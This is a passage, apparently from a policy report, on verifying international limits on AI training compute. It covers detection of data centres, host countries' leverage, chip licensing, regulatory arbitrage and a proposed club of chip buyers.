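| Maximum training run | First phase in Abu Dhabi (253,000 H100-equivalents) | A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents |
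|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 3 hours | 3 days |
| 10^25 operations | 27 hours | 29 days |
| 10^27 operations | 114 days | 8 years |

The highest limit would allow every model released so far that has an estimate, including GPT-6 Astra. Under either of the lower limits, a country with a few modest data centres could host a violation within weeks, so an agreement that covered 95% of the world's compute could fail because of a violation in the other 5%.

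Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can spot most sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, without the host's help. Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings, and a government might manage to hide a larger one. Satellites also can't show what the chips inside a known site are doing. Other methods need the host's cooperation, because only its utilities have the electricity records and it can bar surveillance aircraft from its airspace.

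A small host could therefore ask for something in return for its consent, such as a guaranteed supply of chips or a seat on the council. If a country stayed out, export controls could stop it from buying more chips, but not from using those it already had.

If inspectors couldn't tell permitted work from banned work, the members would need a cruder method. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that states could, as a last resort, switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. Any host can do this without special technology, but it would end ordinary AI use on those chips, so countries that depended on AI services would be reluctant to agree.

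An agreement could also give hosts power over chips in other countries. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a system in which chips need regular operating licences and each bloc of states can withhold licences from the others. A bloc with few data centres could then stop much of the computing in the United States. The United States would have to agree to give it that power, presumably in return for the same power over others.

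It is uncertain whether the United States would join any such treaty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a country's own interests could lead it to support a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the practical questions of whether anyone could verify such an agreement and whether states would accept the monitoring. Hosts could help with verification by testing power meters and inspections at their own sites before a treaty exists.

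### Losing sites to less strict hosts

A group of strict hosts might drive data centres to countries with weaker rules, as happened when Singapore stopped approving new sites and many companies built in Johor. Heim and colleagues expect some governments, especially those that doubt AI is dangerous, to attract companies with light regulation, as Ireland did with low taxes. Companies also use this argument to oppose new rules, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that OpenAI has warned of "regulatory arbitrage", in which AI development moves to places with little oversight. The paper is sceptical of such warnings and calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI largely a myth.

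Mild rules may not drive many companies away, because moving is costly. A company would accept an inspection if moving meant a delay that cost it more, and a developer with a site already running would have even more to lose by leaving. Heim and colleagues call for research on how readily companies would move. Without it, nobody can say how strict the rules could be before companies left.

Hosts could also agree on common standards. Heim and colleagues suggest a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. They point out that most governments want to stop organised crime and terrorism, but some may see lax AI rules as a way to attract investment. A standards body would therefore need a way to penalise countries that stayed out.

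Their strongest proposal is a club whose members alone could buy advanced chips. A country with weak rules would be excluded, so it would have no advanced chips for its data centres. But hosts couldn't run this club without the United States, which controls most of the supply. If a group excluded the United States, developers could avoid its rules by building there, most obviously in Texas. The club might also hurt American chipmakers by shrinking their market, and it would work only while the United States and its partners stayed ahead in chips. If Huawei could supply as many good chips as Nvidia, a country outside the club could fill its data centres with Huawei's.
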